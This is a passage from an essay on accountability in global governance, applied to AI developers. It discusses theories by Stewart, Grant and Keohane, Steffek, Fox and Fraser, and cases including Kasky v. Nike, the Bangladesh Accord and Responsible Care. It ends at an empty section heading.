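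Stewart attributes this disregard mainly to the narrow missions of global regulators. Officials whose task is to liberalise trade or finance infrastructure have little incentive to find out what happens to anyone outside that task. The WTO's intellectual property rules correct one kind of disregard by requiring member states to protect the patents of foreign companies, which national authorities might otherwise neglect. But the same rules can create another kind by putting essential medicines beyond the reach of poor patients, whose health is outside the mission.

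He also draws on work by the scholars Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, who give two political reasons. First, when governments move a decision to the global level, presidents and ministers negotiate it, and they often side with well-organised industries. Legislatures and courts, which can protect weaker groups at home, play little part in the negotiations. Second, splitting global regulation among many separate bodies favours powerful states, because poorer countries find it harder to join forces across trade, finance and other subjects.

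In Stewart's view, the result is strong international regimes for trade and investment and weak ones for health and the environment. He calls these gaps structural disregard. If campaigners ask the trade body to fill one, it can reply, sometimes correctly, that the matter is outside its remit.

Narrow missions are the most persuasive explanation for this disregard, because they also account for failures by bodies with admirable aims. For example, Stewart reports that the Kyoto Protocol's carbon-credit scheme certified industrial tree farms for the carbon they saved without considering their other environmental and social effects. An international body that worked only to prevent AI catastrophes could similarly neglect people whom a model harms in ordinary ways. Stewart's cases show that disregard happens but not how common it is, and he accepts that some global bodies have missions that favour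 weaker groups.

Stewart doubts that the obvious remedy, giving those groups a vote, will often work, because powerful members do not want to share authority and scattered groups are hard to represent. He also counts a mechanism as accountability only if identifiable people have the authority to obtain an account, evaluate it and impose a sanction or obtain some other remedy. This definition excludes market and reputational pressure, and under it, most of the power to hold global regulators to account belongs to the states and funders that already control them. For everyone else, review by a court or tribunal is generally the most promising route.

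### Substitutes for a direct claim

In a 2006 article on non-electoral accountability, Terry Macdonald and Kate Macdonald take a more favorable view of informal mechanisms. They argue that elections are only one way to give people democratic control over those who hold power over them. Other mechanisms can do this if they make the use of power transparent and allow the people affected to restrain it.

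Their case is the global garment industry. A clothing brand often does not own the factories that make its clothes, but its prices and deadlines influence wages and working hours there. A seamstress in such a factory cannot vote the brand's managers out, and her own government may be unable or unwilling to help her. But if she can report unpaid overtime to a union or a factory inspector, the complaint may reach the brand's customers, giving the brand a reason to pressure the factory.

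This pressure does not depend on a breach of law. Grant and Keohane note that Nike had not necessarily broken any laws when critics campaigned against it in the late 1990s for hiring contractors that used sweatshop labour. They objected that workers in countries such as Vietnam and the Dominican Republic earned very little for making goods that sold for many times their production cost.

The seamstress has some control over this process because she can start it and supply the evidence. But customers decide whether anything follows, and she has no remedy if they lose interest. Stewart would say she has a means of influence but no accountability mechanism. Stewart's view makes it clearer what she still lacks, though the Macdonalds' view makes it clearer that she is less powerless than before.

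Sometimes the affected people do not take part and somebody else acts for them, which Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an unequal world*, calls surrogate accountability. She argues that on the standard view, which requires sanctions, weak people cannot hold powerful ones accountable because they have no means to sanction them. Since inequality is unlikely to disappear soon, she looks for a second-best arrangement, in which a third party imposes the sanction on behalf of the weak.

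Suppose a campaign group in a rich country sues an AI developer whose model made a fraud possible in a poor country. The group can afford lawyers and knows the courts, so the developer may take the case more seriously than a letter from the victims. But the group also chooses which victims to help. It might settle for a change in the developer's policy when the victims wanted their money back, and they would have no power to remove it as their representative. Rubenstein argues that surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts on behalf of those harmed, has some advantages over standard accountability but is usually inferior, and that people should judge it by different criteria.

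A surrogate can also get the facts wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that Brent Spar, a disused oil installation that Shell planned to sink, contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount. This problem is separate from whether campaign groups represent anyone, since even a group with a clear mandate could have made the same mistake.

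### Whether technology companies can fill the gap

Companies sometimes offer to supply the missing accountability by publishing information, consulting the public or promising to respect human rights. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political scientists Erman and Furendal consider how much this can achieve. They distinguish three kinds of authority that organisations outside government can have. Epistemic authority comes from being a trusted judge of knowledge, as when a developer's research papers inform regulation. Market authority comes from economic power. Moral authority comes from a mission widely regarded as good, such as the Red Cross's.

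Their argument depends on the difference between a "democratic agent" and an "agent of democracy". A democratic agent makes policies or laws for others who have authorised it to do so, either directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when their governments appoint the European Commission. An agent of democracy only strengthens democratic values, such as transparency and accountability, in its own decision-making. Technology companies could become agents of democracy if their promises are sincere, but they are not democratic agents because nobody authorised them to decide for the public, and good results cannot make up for that.

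The claim that companies could strengthen accountability is the weaker half of the argument. Erman and Furendal base it mainly on companies' public support for democratic values, which they acknowledge may be "ethics washing", a way to win consumers' trust. They also note that OpenAI lobbied legislators during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A company can lobby and still sincerely support accountability, but OpenAI's lobbying shows that a developer may try to influence the rules it will be held to. A better test of sincerity is whether a company acts on the values it professes when doing so is expensive, for instance by publishing an evaluation that gives customers a reason to leave.

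Erman and Furendal are more convincing when they deny that companies can democratize AI governance, although this does not rule out every role for a private body. Governments have given the Red Cross a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor humanitarian law, and Erman and Furendal accept that such delegation can turn a non-state organisation into a democratic agent. They think this is unlikely for companies with market authority. A legislature could in principle delegate some task to a developer, but if the task were to judge the developer's own conduct, the developer would be both the power-holder and the forum, and the legislature's authorisation would not fix that.

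Erman and Furendal's definition of democracy is in tension with their test for a democratic agent. They define governance as democratic to the extent that the people affected have a say on equal terms, which is the participation model. But they disqualify companies for lack of authorisation, which is the delegation model. Within a single democracy, the two models usually give the same result. At the global level, a body that European governments had properly authorised would count as a democratic agent even if most of the people affected by its AI rules lived outside Europe and had no say in them. Authorisation by only some of the people affected is therefore not enough to meet their definition of democracy.

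Accountability demands less than democratization, however, because a developer can answer to people who never authorised it. In the invented case of the ten countries, the developer's worldwide complaints office lets people in all ten ask for an explanation, but the developer can close it. Suppose the legislatures of the two countries with binding rules require every developer that sells there to keep such an office open, and let foreigners take unanswered complaints to those countries' regulators. People in the other eight countries would still have no vote on the rules, but they could demand an explanation that the developer would have to give.

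## Enforceability: what can follow a bad verdict

A developer that has to explain itself to people in ten countries may still face no penalty if its explanation is poor. Enforceability adds a penalty that the developer cannot simply refuse. Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms for penalizing power-holders in world politics. Each lets a different party impose the penalty, and some penalties are much easier to escape than others.

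### The seven mechanisms

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | What the power-holder loses | Can it refuse the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Pay, duties or a post | An employee cannot, but the organisation has no superior |
| Supervisory | States or other bodies that oversee it | Freedom to act; its leaders may lose office | Not while it depends on the supervisor |
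| Fiscal | Funders | Money | Only if it can find other funders |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from some of its authority to a person's liberty | Not where the court can enforce its orders |
| Market | Investors and customers | Sales, or access to cheap capital | It cannot make them stay, but it may replace them |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation and support | Only if it can manage without them |
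| Public reputational | Peers and the general public | Prestige and trust | No, but it may be strong enough to bear the loss |

The last column is an interpretation of Grant and Keohane's account, because they do not rate the mechanisms by how easily a power-holder can refuse the penalty.

Hierarchical accountability works inside an organisation. An engineer who hides a bad test result from her managers can lose her bonus or her job, and she cannot refuse the penalty. Such penalties help outsiders only if the managers want to punish conduct that harms outsiders.

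In supervisory accountability, one organisation oversees another. An executive board of state representatives makes the World Bank's policy, and Grant and Keohane note that senior Bank officials who severely antagonise the US government, such as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, have to resign. A company's main supervisor is the state that charters it.

Fiscal accountability helped the English Parliament gain power over the Crown in the seventeenth century, because the Crown needed money that Parliament could withhold. Grant and Keohane give the withholding of UN dues as a modern example. Anyone who provides the funds can impose fiscal sanctions, whether or not their complaint is fair. An AI developer that depended on one government's contracts would be very exposed to such sanctions, much more so than one with many investors.

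Courts decide whether the power-holder obeyed the law, which is a narrower question than the other forums ask. A company can often ignore a judgment from a country where it has no property to seize.

Grant and Keohane stress that market accountability is owed to investors and consumers, not to an abstract force called "the market". Lenders who dislike a government's policies can charge it more interest, and shoppers can avoid a brand. But the company may replace the customers it loses, especially if the new ones care less about its conduct.

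Organisations also judge their peers. After Greenpeace overestimated the oil on the Brent Spar, an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's original figures. Other groups and the press will be reluctant to work with a campaign group that raises too many false alarms. Rival laboratories might similarly stop cooperating with an AI developer on safety research, though this would matter little to a developer that prefers to work alone.

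Public reputational accountability can operate even where all the other mechanisms are missing. In early 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that its planned attack on Iraq was legitimate. The United States was powerful enough to attack anyway, but it could not avoid the damage to its reputation.

States can use supervision and courts against companies at home, but at the global level only market and reputational pressure remains. Grant and Keohane call sanctions the weak point of global accountability because only the powerful can impose them. They also note that the world has no working system for civil claims and no ombudsman. Whether a company faces any enforceable accountability outside its home state therefore depends largely on whether lost customers and a damaged reputation count as enforcement.

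### Whether lost customers count

The first argument for counting reputational damage as a consequence is its size. A brand can lose more in sales than any court would fine it, and the loss is not confined to one country. A company can spend years appealing a fine, but it cannot appeal its customers' decision to buy elsewhere. Some businesses depend almost entirely on trust. When the two top editors of the *New York Times* resigned in 2003, one commentator said they had to, because a media company has nothing to sell except its credibility. Bovens also counts bad publicity as a consequence.

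But customers usually leave for reasons unrelated to a verdict, such as an AI model being slow, and they may keep using a dangerous model because it is cheap. Nobody who judges the company can tell them to leave. The penalty can also fall on the wrong firm or the wrong conduct. Shell lost some of its reputation over a false figure. Heavy criticism of the World Bank for building big dams made it likely to avoid all of them, even those that would have helped poor countries. Stewart excludes such pressure because no identifiable person has the authority to apply it.

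Excluding every market loss from enforcement seems too strict. Suppose a hospital group buys an AI model under a contract that lets it cancel if an outside evaluator finds the model unsafe. The group is identifiable, both sides know the standard, and the developer cannot refuse the cancellation. This is enforcement in the ordinary sense, although it serves only the hospitals and their patients. Now suppose a newspaper reports the same defect, and some of the model's ten million users might cancel their subscriptions. Such diffuse pressure can change a company's behaviour, but it does not make a verdict enforceable, because no one is in a position to impose the consequence.

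### When a penalty is large enough

A penalty that a company cannot refuse may still be too small or too unlikely to matter. A simple condition from the economics of law enforcement says that a company which cares only about money will comply when

chance of detection and punishment × penalty > gain from breach.

Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping a legally required safety test. The fine is $50 million, but the regulator manages to impose it in only half of the cases it detects. The table shows how the developer's calculation changes with the share of breaches the regulator detects.

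| Breaches detected | Chance of a fine | Expected fine (million dollars) | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5 | Skip the test |
| 40% | 20% | 10 | Both cost the same |
| 60% | 30% | 15 | Run the test |

The regulator could also raise the fine. At a detection rate of 20 percent, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, which might be more than a small company owns. With a $20 million fine, even perfect detection would not be enough, because half of $20 million only equals the saving. A rich power-holder can then treat the penalty as a price, as the European Union did when it put up with retaliatory tariffs in the beef hormone dispute.

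The gain from a breach may also be much larger than the cost of the test. If skipping the test lets the developer release its model a month before a rival, and that month is worth $200 million, a $50 million fine is too small even if detection is certain. Managers do not think only about money, and they act on their perceived chance of punishment, which may be far from the true one. But the condition shows why penalties and inspections each achieve little without the other.

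A purely voluntary promise has no legal penalty to put into this calculation. Consumer-protection law and contract can each supply one.

### A promise as advertising: the case against Nike

Laws against misleading customers can apply to what a company says about its own conduct, as the California Supreme Court held in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002). From October 1996, journalists and campaigners reported that workers at Nike's suppliers in Asia earned less than the legal minimum wage, worked illegal amounts of overtime and faced toxic chemicals without proper protection. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage and that the factories complied with local safety rules. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements for a report it had commissioned, which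 found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike on behalf of the public, alleging that these replies were false or misleading. California law at the time allowed anyone to bring such a case, so he had to show only that Nike's statements were likely to deceive people, not that Nike had harmed him. He asked the court to make Nike give up money it had gained unlawfully and run a court-approved publicity campaign to correct any false statements. California law could apply to a dispute about factories in Vietnam and Indonesia because the case was about what Nike had told Californian consumers.

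Nike argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its statements. Two lower courts agreed and dismissed the case because they regarded the statements as part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court reversed this by four votes to three. It held that Nike was a seller addressing buyers and had made factual claims about its own operations to promote its sales. This made the statements commercial speech, which the constitution does not protect when it is false or misleading. The court added that Nike could still defend its labour practices in public as long as it told the truth.

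The judges ruled at a preliminary stage, when they had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true, so they did not find that Nike had lied. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the US Supreme Court accepted the case and then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it. Nike and Kasky settled later that year, so no court established whether the statements were accurate. In 2004 Californian voters changed the rule so that a private person can sue only if they have lost money or property.

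Even in its 2002 form, this route enforced honesty more than good conduct. Nike could have complied either by improving the factories or by saying less about them. A court can test a company's claim that it inspects every supplier, but it has very little to examine in a statement that the company cares about workers. The remedies also did little for the people in the factories. A private plaintiff could generally obtain only restitution and an order to stop or correct the conduct. Restitution returns money to those from whom the company took it, who in this case would have been shoe buyers.

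### A promise as a contract: the Bangladesh Accord

A contract can require a company to act and let workers' representatives demand that it does. In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Forty clothing brands and retailers, two global trade union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions soon signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015, 220 brands had joined. No law forced brands to sign, but those that did accepted binding duties for five years. They had to make their suppliers repair safety hazards by set deadlines and agree to commercial terms that made the repairs affordable for the suppliers.

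The arbitration clause let the unions enforce these duties. A dispute went first to a seven-member steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, in which the parties accept a private tribunal's decision, and ask a national court to enforce the result. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) praised the agreement but argued that a specialist should have reviewed the clause's wording.

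The two global federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the clause to bring cases against one brand in July 2016 and another in October 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) describes both cases. The two sides agreed on the procedural rules and on The Hague as the legal seat, and a three-member tribunal was formed in February 2017. In September it ruled that it could hear both claims and ordered that the brands' names remain confidential. The parties settled one case in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, before a hearing planned for March. The tribunal closed the cases in July 2018, after both brands had met the terms of their settlements, without ruling on whether either had broken the agreement.

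The unions did not disclose the amount of the December settlement. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that the January one came to $2.3 million. Of this, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 each, and the rest went to a union fund for workers in supply chains. When the unions filed the case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished the required repairs. A year later, one supplier had gone from roughly 50 percent complete to over 90 percent, while many others were still near 50 percent. These figures come from the side that brought the claim. They suggest that the threat of a judgment had some effect but did not produce full compliance.

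The Accord as a whole did better. By January 2018 its engineers had inspected more than 1,800 factories, and the factories had repaired 83 percent of the hazards found in the first round. It is hard to say how much of this came from the arbitration clause, because only two of more than 200 brands faced a claim and the figures include no comparison with similar factories outside the agreement.

The Accord gave outsiders much more power to enforce it than Nike's statements had. The unions did not have to show that anyone had deceived a customer, and the money went towards safer factories. But they could bring claims only against brands that had signed. They also depended on lawyers who worked for free, and affected people without a union's support would have found it hard to bring such claims. Signatories were bound for the five years, though they could decline to sign the next agreement. Successor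 agreements have continued the programme in Bangladesh and extended the model to Pakistan.

### Responsible Care: a promise without a penalty

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself with no real sanctions. Between 1980 and 1990, the decade of the Bhopal disaster, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the failures of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the programme worked.

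The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could in principle satisfy the duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One member of the association's board described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but never had, and competition law limited the penalties that companies could agree to impose on each other.

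Scholars disagreed about what such a programme would achieve. Some expected it to work by embarrassing executives in front of their peers, spreading new values and sharing technical knowledge. Others expected poor performers to join for the good name and then do little, which would be easy as long as outsiders could not tell them from other members.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the toxic emissions reports that American plants have to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect. About 130 of the firms belonged to it in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of phosgene does far more harm than a pound of methanol. They estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would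 normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

The firms that joined were dirtier than comparable firms. They were also larger and better known, so some may have joined to protect a valuable brand. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or plant with itself over time, but this method can detect an effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. They are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more accurately.

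The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same ten years. A member could have cited this as proof of success, and only the comparison with non-members shows why that would have been misleading. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. If he is right, reputational pressure does affect companies, but a voluntary programme can shelter some of them from it.

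A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that firms choose whether to join by using instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. The study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of ordinary progress. The estimate depends on the instruments being valid, but it makes the earlier result harder to attribute to the kind of firm that joined.

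*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a later reform of the programme, in 2005, that required all participants to obtain certification from an independent body. Certification doesn't appear to have reduced emissions at members' plants. This is what we would expect from the deterrence condition if outside checks raise the chance of detection but the penalty stays small.

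Sanctions are only part of the explanation for the Accord's better record. The Accord also had its own inspectors and fixed deadlines, and repairs to a fire door are easier to count and complete than reductions in pollution. The American nuclear industry is a closer comparison for Responsible Care because it also set up a body to regulate its own members. That body had little power of its own but could rely on the government's nuclear regulator. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. King and Lenox cite a study in which Joseph Rees judged this system highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, though the system covered fewer companies than Responsible Care and they competed less.

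King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups. King later argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through the coercive power of campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. But outsiders can only punish what they can detect. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promise because American law required each plant to report its emissions, and they thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

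## Public visibility: when disclosure becomes public judgement

Anyone could read the emissions reports that King and Lenox used, but most readers would have seen only a long list of chemicals and weights. King and Lenox needed a statistical model to show that members of Responsible Care were not improving faster than other firms. Public visibility lets anyone read the account and judge it, but an account that is merely on display is public in the weakest sense, because nobody has to read it or reply to it. Some theorists think "public" should mean much more than this.

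### Answering to the wider public

In *Public Accountability and the Public Sphere of International Governance*, Steffek (2008) argues that public accountability should mean only that power-holders answer critical questions and comments from the wider public. Officials, experts and private organisations often make rules for the European Union and other international bodies through informal networks, so outsiders can hardly tell who decided what. Network members may answer to governments, courts and each other, but Steffek thinks they rarely answer to citizens, and that recent scholarship has made this harder to notice.

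He first complains that scholars have replaced citizens with "stakeholders". The word comes from management writing, where it means someone who has an interest in a firm but does not own it. Citizens can question their government without proving that they have a stake in the matter, but someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. In practice, an institution invites certain groups to a consultation and leaves out everyone else. A developer that discussed a new model with a dozen expert groups could truthfully claim to have consulted stakeholders, even if none of its ten million users had heard about the discussions.

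His second complaint is about the principal–agent model, which economists developed for contracts in which one person hires another and must monitor the work. Steffek accepts this model where states give an international body a specific task, but he thinks it describes voters badly. A voter chooses between two or three realistic options that each cover dozens of issues, so the vote is not an instruction to do anything in particular. In international bodies, the model also makes governments the main principals and treats the public as one outside group among many. Governments can abuse that position. Steffek cites Miles Kahler's research on the International Monetary Fund, where member governments blocked moves towards greater openness to the public.

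The third complaint is that "public accountability" has become an umbrella term. Bovens puts five kinds of accountability under it, including accountability to courts and to professional peers. Only the last of Grant and Keohane's seven mechanisms mentions the general public, which shares the role with peers. Steffek does not object to courts or ombudsmen, but they hear one person or company at a time, usually about a broken rule or poor administration, and cannot hold anyone to account for a lawful but unwise policy. The complaint is a little unfair to Bovens, who also ties the word "public" to openness. But openness alone would not satisfy Steffek, because a hearing can be open without anyone discussing it.

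His argument needs some adjusting before it applies to companies, because he keeps the conventional division between managers, who answer for results, and holders of public authority, who answer to the people. His complaint about stakeholders is also weaker at the global level, where there is no world citizenry for them to replace. It is still a good warning about consultations, since a company that picks its stakeholders is choosing the forum it answers to.

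Steffek presents public debate as one of three parts of democratic accountability. Voters can remove a politician, courts can strike down a decision, and public criticism can damage a reputation. He calls the reputational penalty "soft" and says it works best when an election or a court case may follow. His two international examples are the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over alleged nepotism and corruption, and Paul Wolfowitz, who resigned as president of the World Bank in 2007. But the European Parliament could dismiss the Commission, and the Bank's executive board could remove its president. The two cases show that publicity can work through an existing power to remove officials. They are weaker evidence of how publicity affects a company whose managers no public body can remove.

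### What the media and civil society have to supply

Most citizens do not have the time or knowledge to follow an international negotiation, so Steffek thinks public accountability depends on the media and organised civil society. He values civil society more as a watchdog than as a representative of citizens.

Monitoring is part of the work. Since 1992 the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian organisation, has published the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which covers international environmental talks. It gives participants a two-sided leaflet each day of a conference and afterwards circulates an analysis of 10,000 to 18,000 words. The *Bulletin*'s editors estimated that about 35,000 people read it. Most were probably specialists, but they could pass the information on, and few newspapers would have printed so much detail.

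Someone also has to translate between experts and everyone else. Steffek describes a study by Maria Paola Ferretti of an online forum where EU citizens could comment on applications to sell genetically modified products. The authorities routinely dismissed these comments as "not pertinent" because the writers did not use the language of scientific risk analysis. Specialist non-profit organisations, which could use it, gradually took over the forum. They helped convey citizens' concerns, but the forum came to resemble the selective consultations that Steffek criticises elsewhere.

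Campaigners can also raise issues that officials have ignored and suggest alternatives. They did this with landmines, and they won wider support for action on violence against women by presenting it as a human rights issue. Steffek argues that such pressure can push an institution out of its routine and into a "crisis mode", in which it reconsiders matters it had set aside, though this does not guarantee change.

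There is weaker evidence that ordinary debate crosses borders. A comparison of newspapers in five EU countries found that they increasingly reported on European politics, but not that they paid more attention to debates in each other's countries or responded to them more often. Steffek concludes that scandals can already cross borders, but that there is much less sign of citizens exchanging views.

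### Where the chain from disclosure to effect breaks

Disclosure affects a decision in four steps. The power-holder releases information, someone interprets it, people debate it, and a decision-maker responds. In the first step, for example, a developer might report that its new model refused 97 percent of harmful requests in a test.

The chain may already break when the developer releases the figure. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, distinguishes "opaque" transparency, which does not reveal how an institution actually behaves, from "clear" transparency, which gives reliable information about its behaviour. The 97 percent figure may be accurate and still opaque, because readers cannot learn from it whether the safety team asked for more time or who overruled it. A memo recording that managers released the model against the team's advice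 would be much clearer, even without numbers.

Readers then have to work out what the figure means. A model with a 97 percent refusal rate will still comply with about 30,000 out of a million similar requests. Whether this is alarming depends on the requests. Instructions for making a nerve agent are harder to find elsewhere than instructions for picking a lock. Readers without this background may be reassured or frightened for no good reason.

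The debate may also never start. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) points out that the public may be able to exert control only in the few cases that attract media attention. If a developer publishes a hundred documents on the same day, people are less likely to discuss the important one.

Even a lively debate may get no useful response. Fox calls accountability "soft" when people can demand answers and "hard" when consequences accompany the answers. The developer might explain its decision at length and change nothing, which would be soft accountability at most. Bovens and Keohane would call it accountability only if consequences were possible. *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* argues that transparency relies on shame, so exposure may not affect the shameless.

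A rough calculation shows why publishing more is often a poor remedy. Suppose the developer has a 90 percent chance of releasing the relevant information. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that someone interprets it correctly, then a 40 percent chance of a serious debate, and then a 30 percent chance that the developer changes its decision. The chance that all four steps succeed is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.054, or about 5 percent.

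Guaranteed release would raise this only to 6 percent, while doubling the chance of a response would raise it to almost 11 percent. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever release is already likely and the later steps are not.

The four-step calculation leaves out one benefit of disclosure. A developer that knows it must publish its test results may fix a defect before anyone sees them. This is part of the old idea that sunlight is the best disinfectant. But managers have little reason to fear publication if they have learned that nobody reads the results or that criticism has no consequences for them. In *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, Fox examines information-based reforms to find the missing links in the sunlight idea.

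### Fraser's two conditions

A debate can influence a developer without being fair. If a few well-connected journalists in San Francisco persuaded the developer to withdraw a model, all four steps would have succeeded, but people elsewhere might have had no part in the discussion. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser sets a stricter test in *Transnationalizing the Public Sphere* (2007). She argues that a public sphere, the space in which people form public opinion by talking to each other, must meet two conditions to serve democracy.

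One condition is legitimacy. Public opinion deserves respect only if the people affected can join the debate as equals. The other is efficacy, which means that public opinion has political force and can make those in power answer for what they do. LSE's *Book Review Transnationalizing the Public Sphere by Nancy Fraser et al* divides each condition in two. Legitimacy requires that the debate includes the right people and that they take part on equal terms. Efficacy requires that opinion can become binding law and that an institution has the capacity to carry out that law.

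Fraser thinks both conditions are hard to meet across borders because the theory behind them assumed a nation-state. In the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account, citizens of one country discussed their national economy in a shared language and through national media, and addressed their opinions to a state that could act on them. Later critics, including Fraser in 1991, objected that poor people, women and minorities did not take part as equals, but they too assumed a single state. People in forty countries who argue about the same company do not share equal political rights, and no state governs them all.

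Language alone can undermine equality. A Bangladeshi shopkeeper who loses money to a fraud carried out with an AI model may be unable to read the developer's safety report because it is in English. A campaign group could translate it. Steffek describes a trade newsletter that appeared in French, Spanish and Portuguese to reach readers in Africa and Latin America. A translation would let the shopkeeper follow the argument, but the developer would still have more reason to listen to an American senator.

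Public opinion lacks efficacy for different reasons at different institutions. The UN General Assembly can turn an opinion into a resolution but usually lacks the capacity to carry it out. A developer has the capacity to restrict or withdraw its own model, but nothing obliges it to act on public opinion. Another institution would have to impose that duty, which is why Fraser connects the public sphere so closely to sovereign power.

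The two conditions, legitimacy and efficacy, set a high standard that national debates also don't fully meet. As Fraser notes, Habermas himself acknowledged that powerful private and bureaucratic interests usually control lawmakers and manipulate opinion. She doesn't want theorists to lower the standard to fit what already exists, or to use an ideal simply to condemn the world. It therefore makes sense to ask how far a particular debate meets each condition. For example, letting people in ten more countries read and discuss a safety report improves legitimacy even if it leaves efficacy unchanged.

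### Direct and indirect public accountability

Many people will never read a technical report, and some evidence about AI would be dangerous to publish. Loi and Spielkamp therefore distinguish two forms of public accountability. In the direct form, an organisation opens its conduct to the public, which questions it without an intermediary. In the indirect form, the organisation opens its records to auditors, who have a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers. Another body, such as a court, can punish the organisation if it refuses or lies. The auditors must themselves be accountable to the public.

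Loi and Spielkamp wrote about government agencies that use AI and found several practical arguments for the direct form, including that publicity discourages misconduct, lets outsiders find errors and helps people decide whether to use a system. These arguments depend on evidence that publicity has these effects. Sometimes a small group of experts could find the errors just as well, and someone applying for a state benefit usually cannot choose a different system.

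Loi and Spielkamp's strongest argument is that citizens who govern themselves are entitled to know how officials use power on their behalf, whether or not they choose to find out. This entitlement does not depend on results. They imagine a company whose software makes an agency's decisions wiser and fairer than the government's own instructions would have done. The population is better off, but unelected people at the company have decided questions that belonged to the citizens. The argument applies most clearly when a government uses a developer's model. It is harder to extend to models sold to private customers, because the developer is not then acting on the citizens' behalf.

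Auditing can serve self-government too if the auditors' powers come from law. Citizens elect legislators, the legislators give auditors a right to information, and courts enforce that right. When a private company chooses to hire an auditor, the auditor's rights come from a contract, and the main penalty is that consumers may stop trusting the company. Loi and Spielkamp examined 16 guidelines on public-sector AI and found little awareness of these differences. Some recommended processes that amount to auditing but did not make clear what would entitle the auditor to an answer.

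Indirect accountability can still be public when the evidence is secret, depending on what else people can see. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to let an auditor test whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. Publishing the models' answers could help someone build one, so the auditor keeps them confidential. The table compares three versions of this law.

| What the auditor publishes | What people can do | What people cannot do |
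|---|---|---|
| The standard, the verdict and the reasons | Dispute the standard or the reasoning, and press for a change in the law | Check the model's answers |
| Only the verdict | Ask the developer to explain a failure | Tell whether the test was strict |
| Nothing, because the auditor reports only to a regulator | Demand a more open system | Discuss any particular verdict |

The first version should count as public accountability, because people can follow most of the argument and there is a good reason for withholding the rest. The second is borderline, because a pass mark means little to someone who does not know the test. In the third, the developer is accountable to a body with public authority and may face a large fine. But no outsider can see the account or the judgement, so the arrangement lacks public visibility however well it works.

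In all three versions, the auditor is supposed to answer to the public, but secrecy also prevents the public from using the hidden evidence to judge whether the auditor did the job well. Financial auditing has the same weakness, and Loi and Spielkamp admit that financial auditing systems often fail, "sometimes spectacularly". The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the American energy company Enron for years, and most outsiders learned how misleading those accounts were only around the time Enron collapsed in 2001.

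A second body could partly solve this problem by rechecking a random sample of the secret evidence and publishing how often it disagreed with the auditor. If the two disagreed in 1 case out of 100, people would have some reason to trust the other verdicts, whereas 30 disagreements would show that something was wrong, and nobody outside would need to read the dangerous answers to know it. The second body would have to be independent of the first, since two auditors who depend on the same developer for their income might make the same mistakes in its favour.

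### Visibility and contestability

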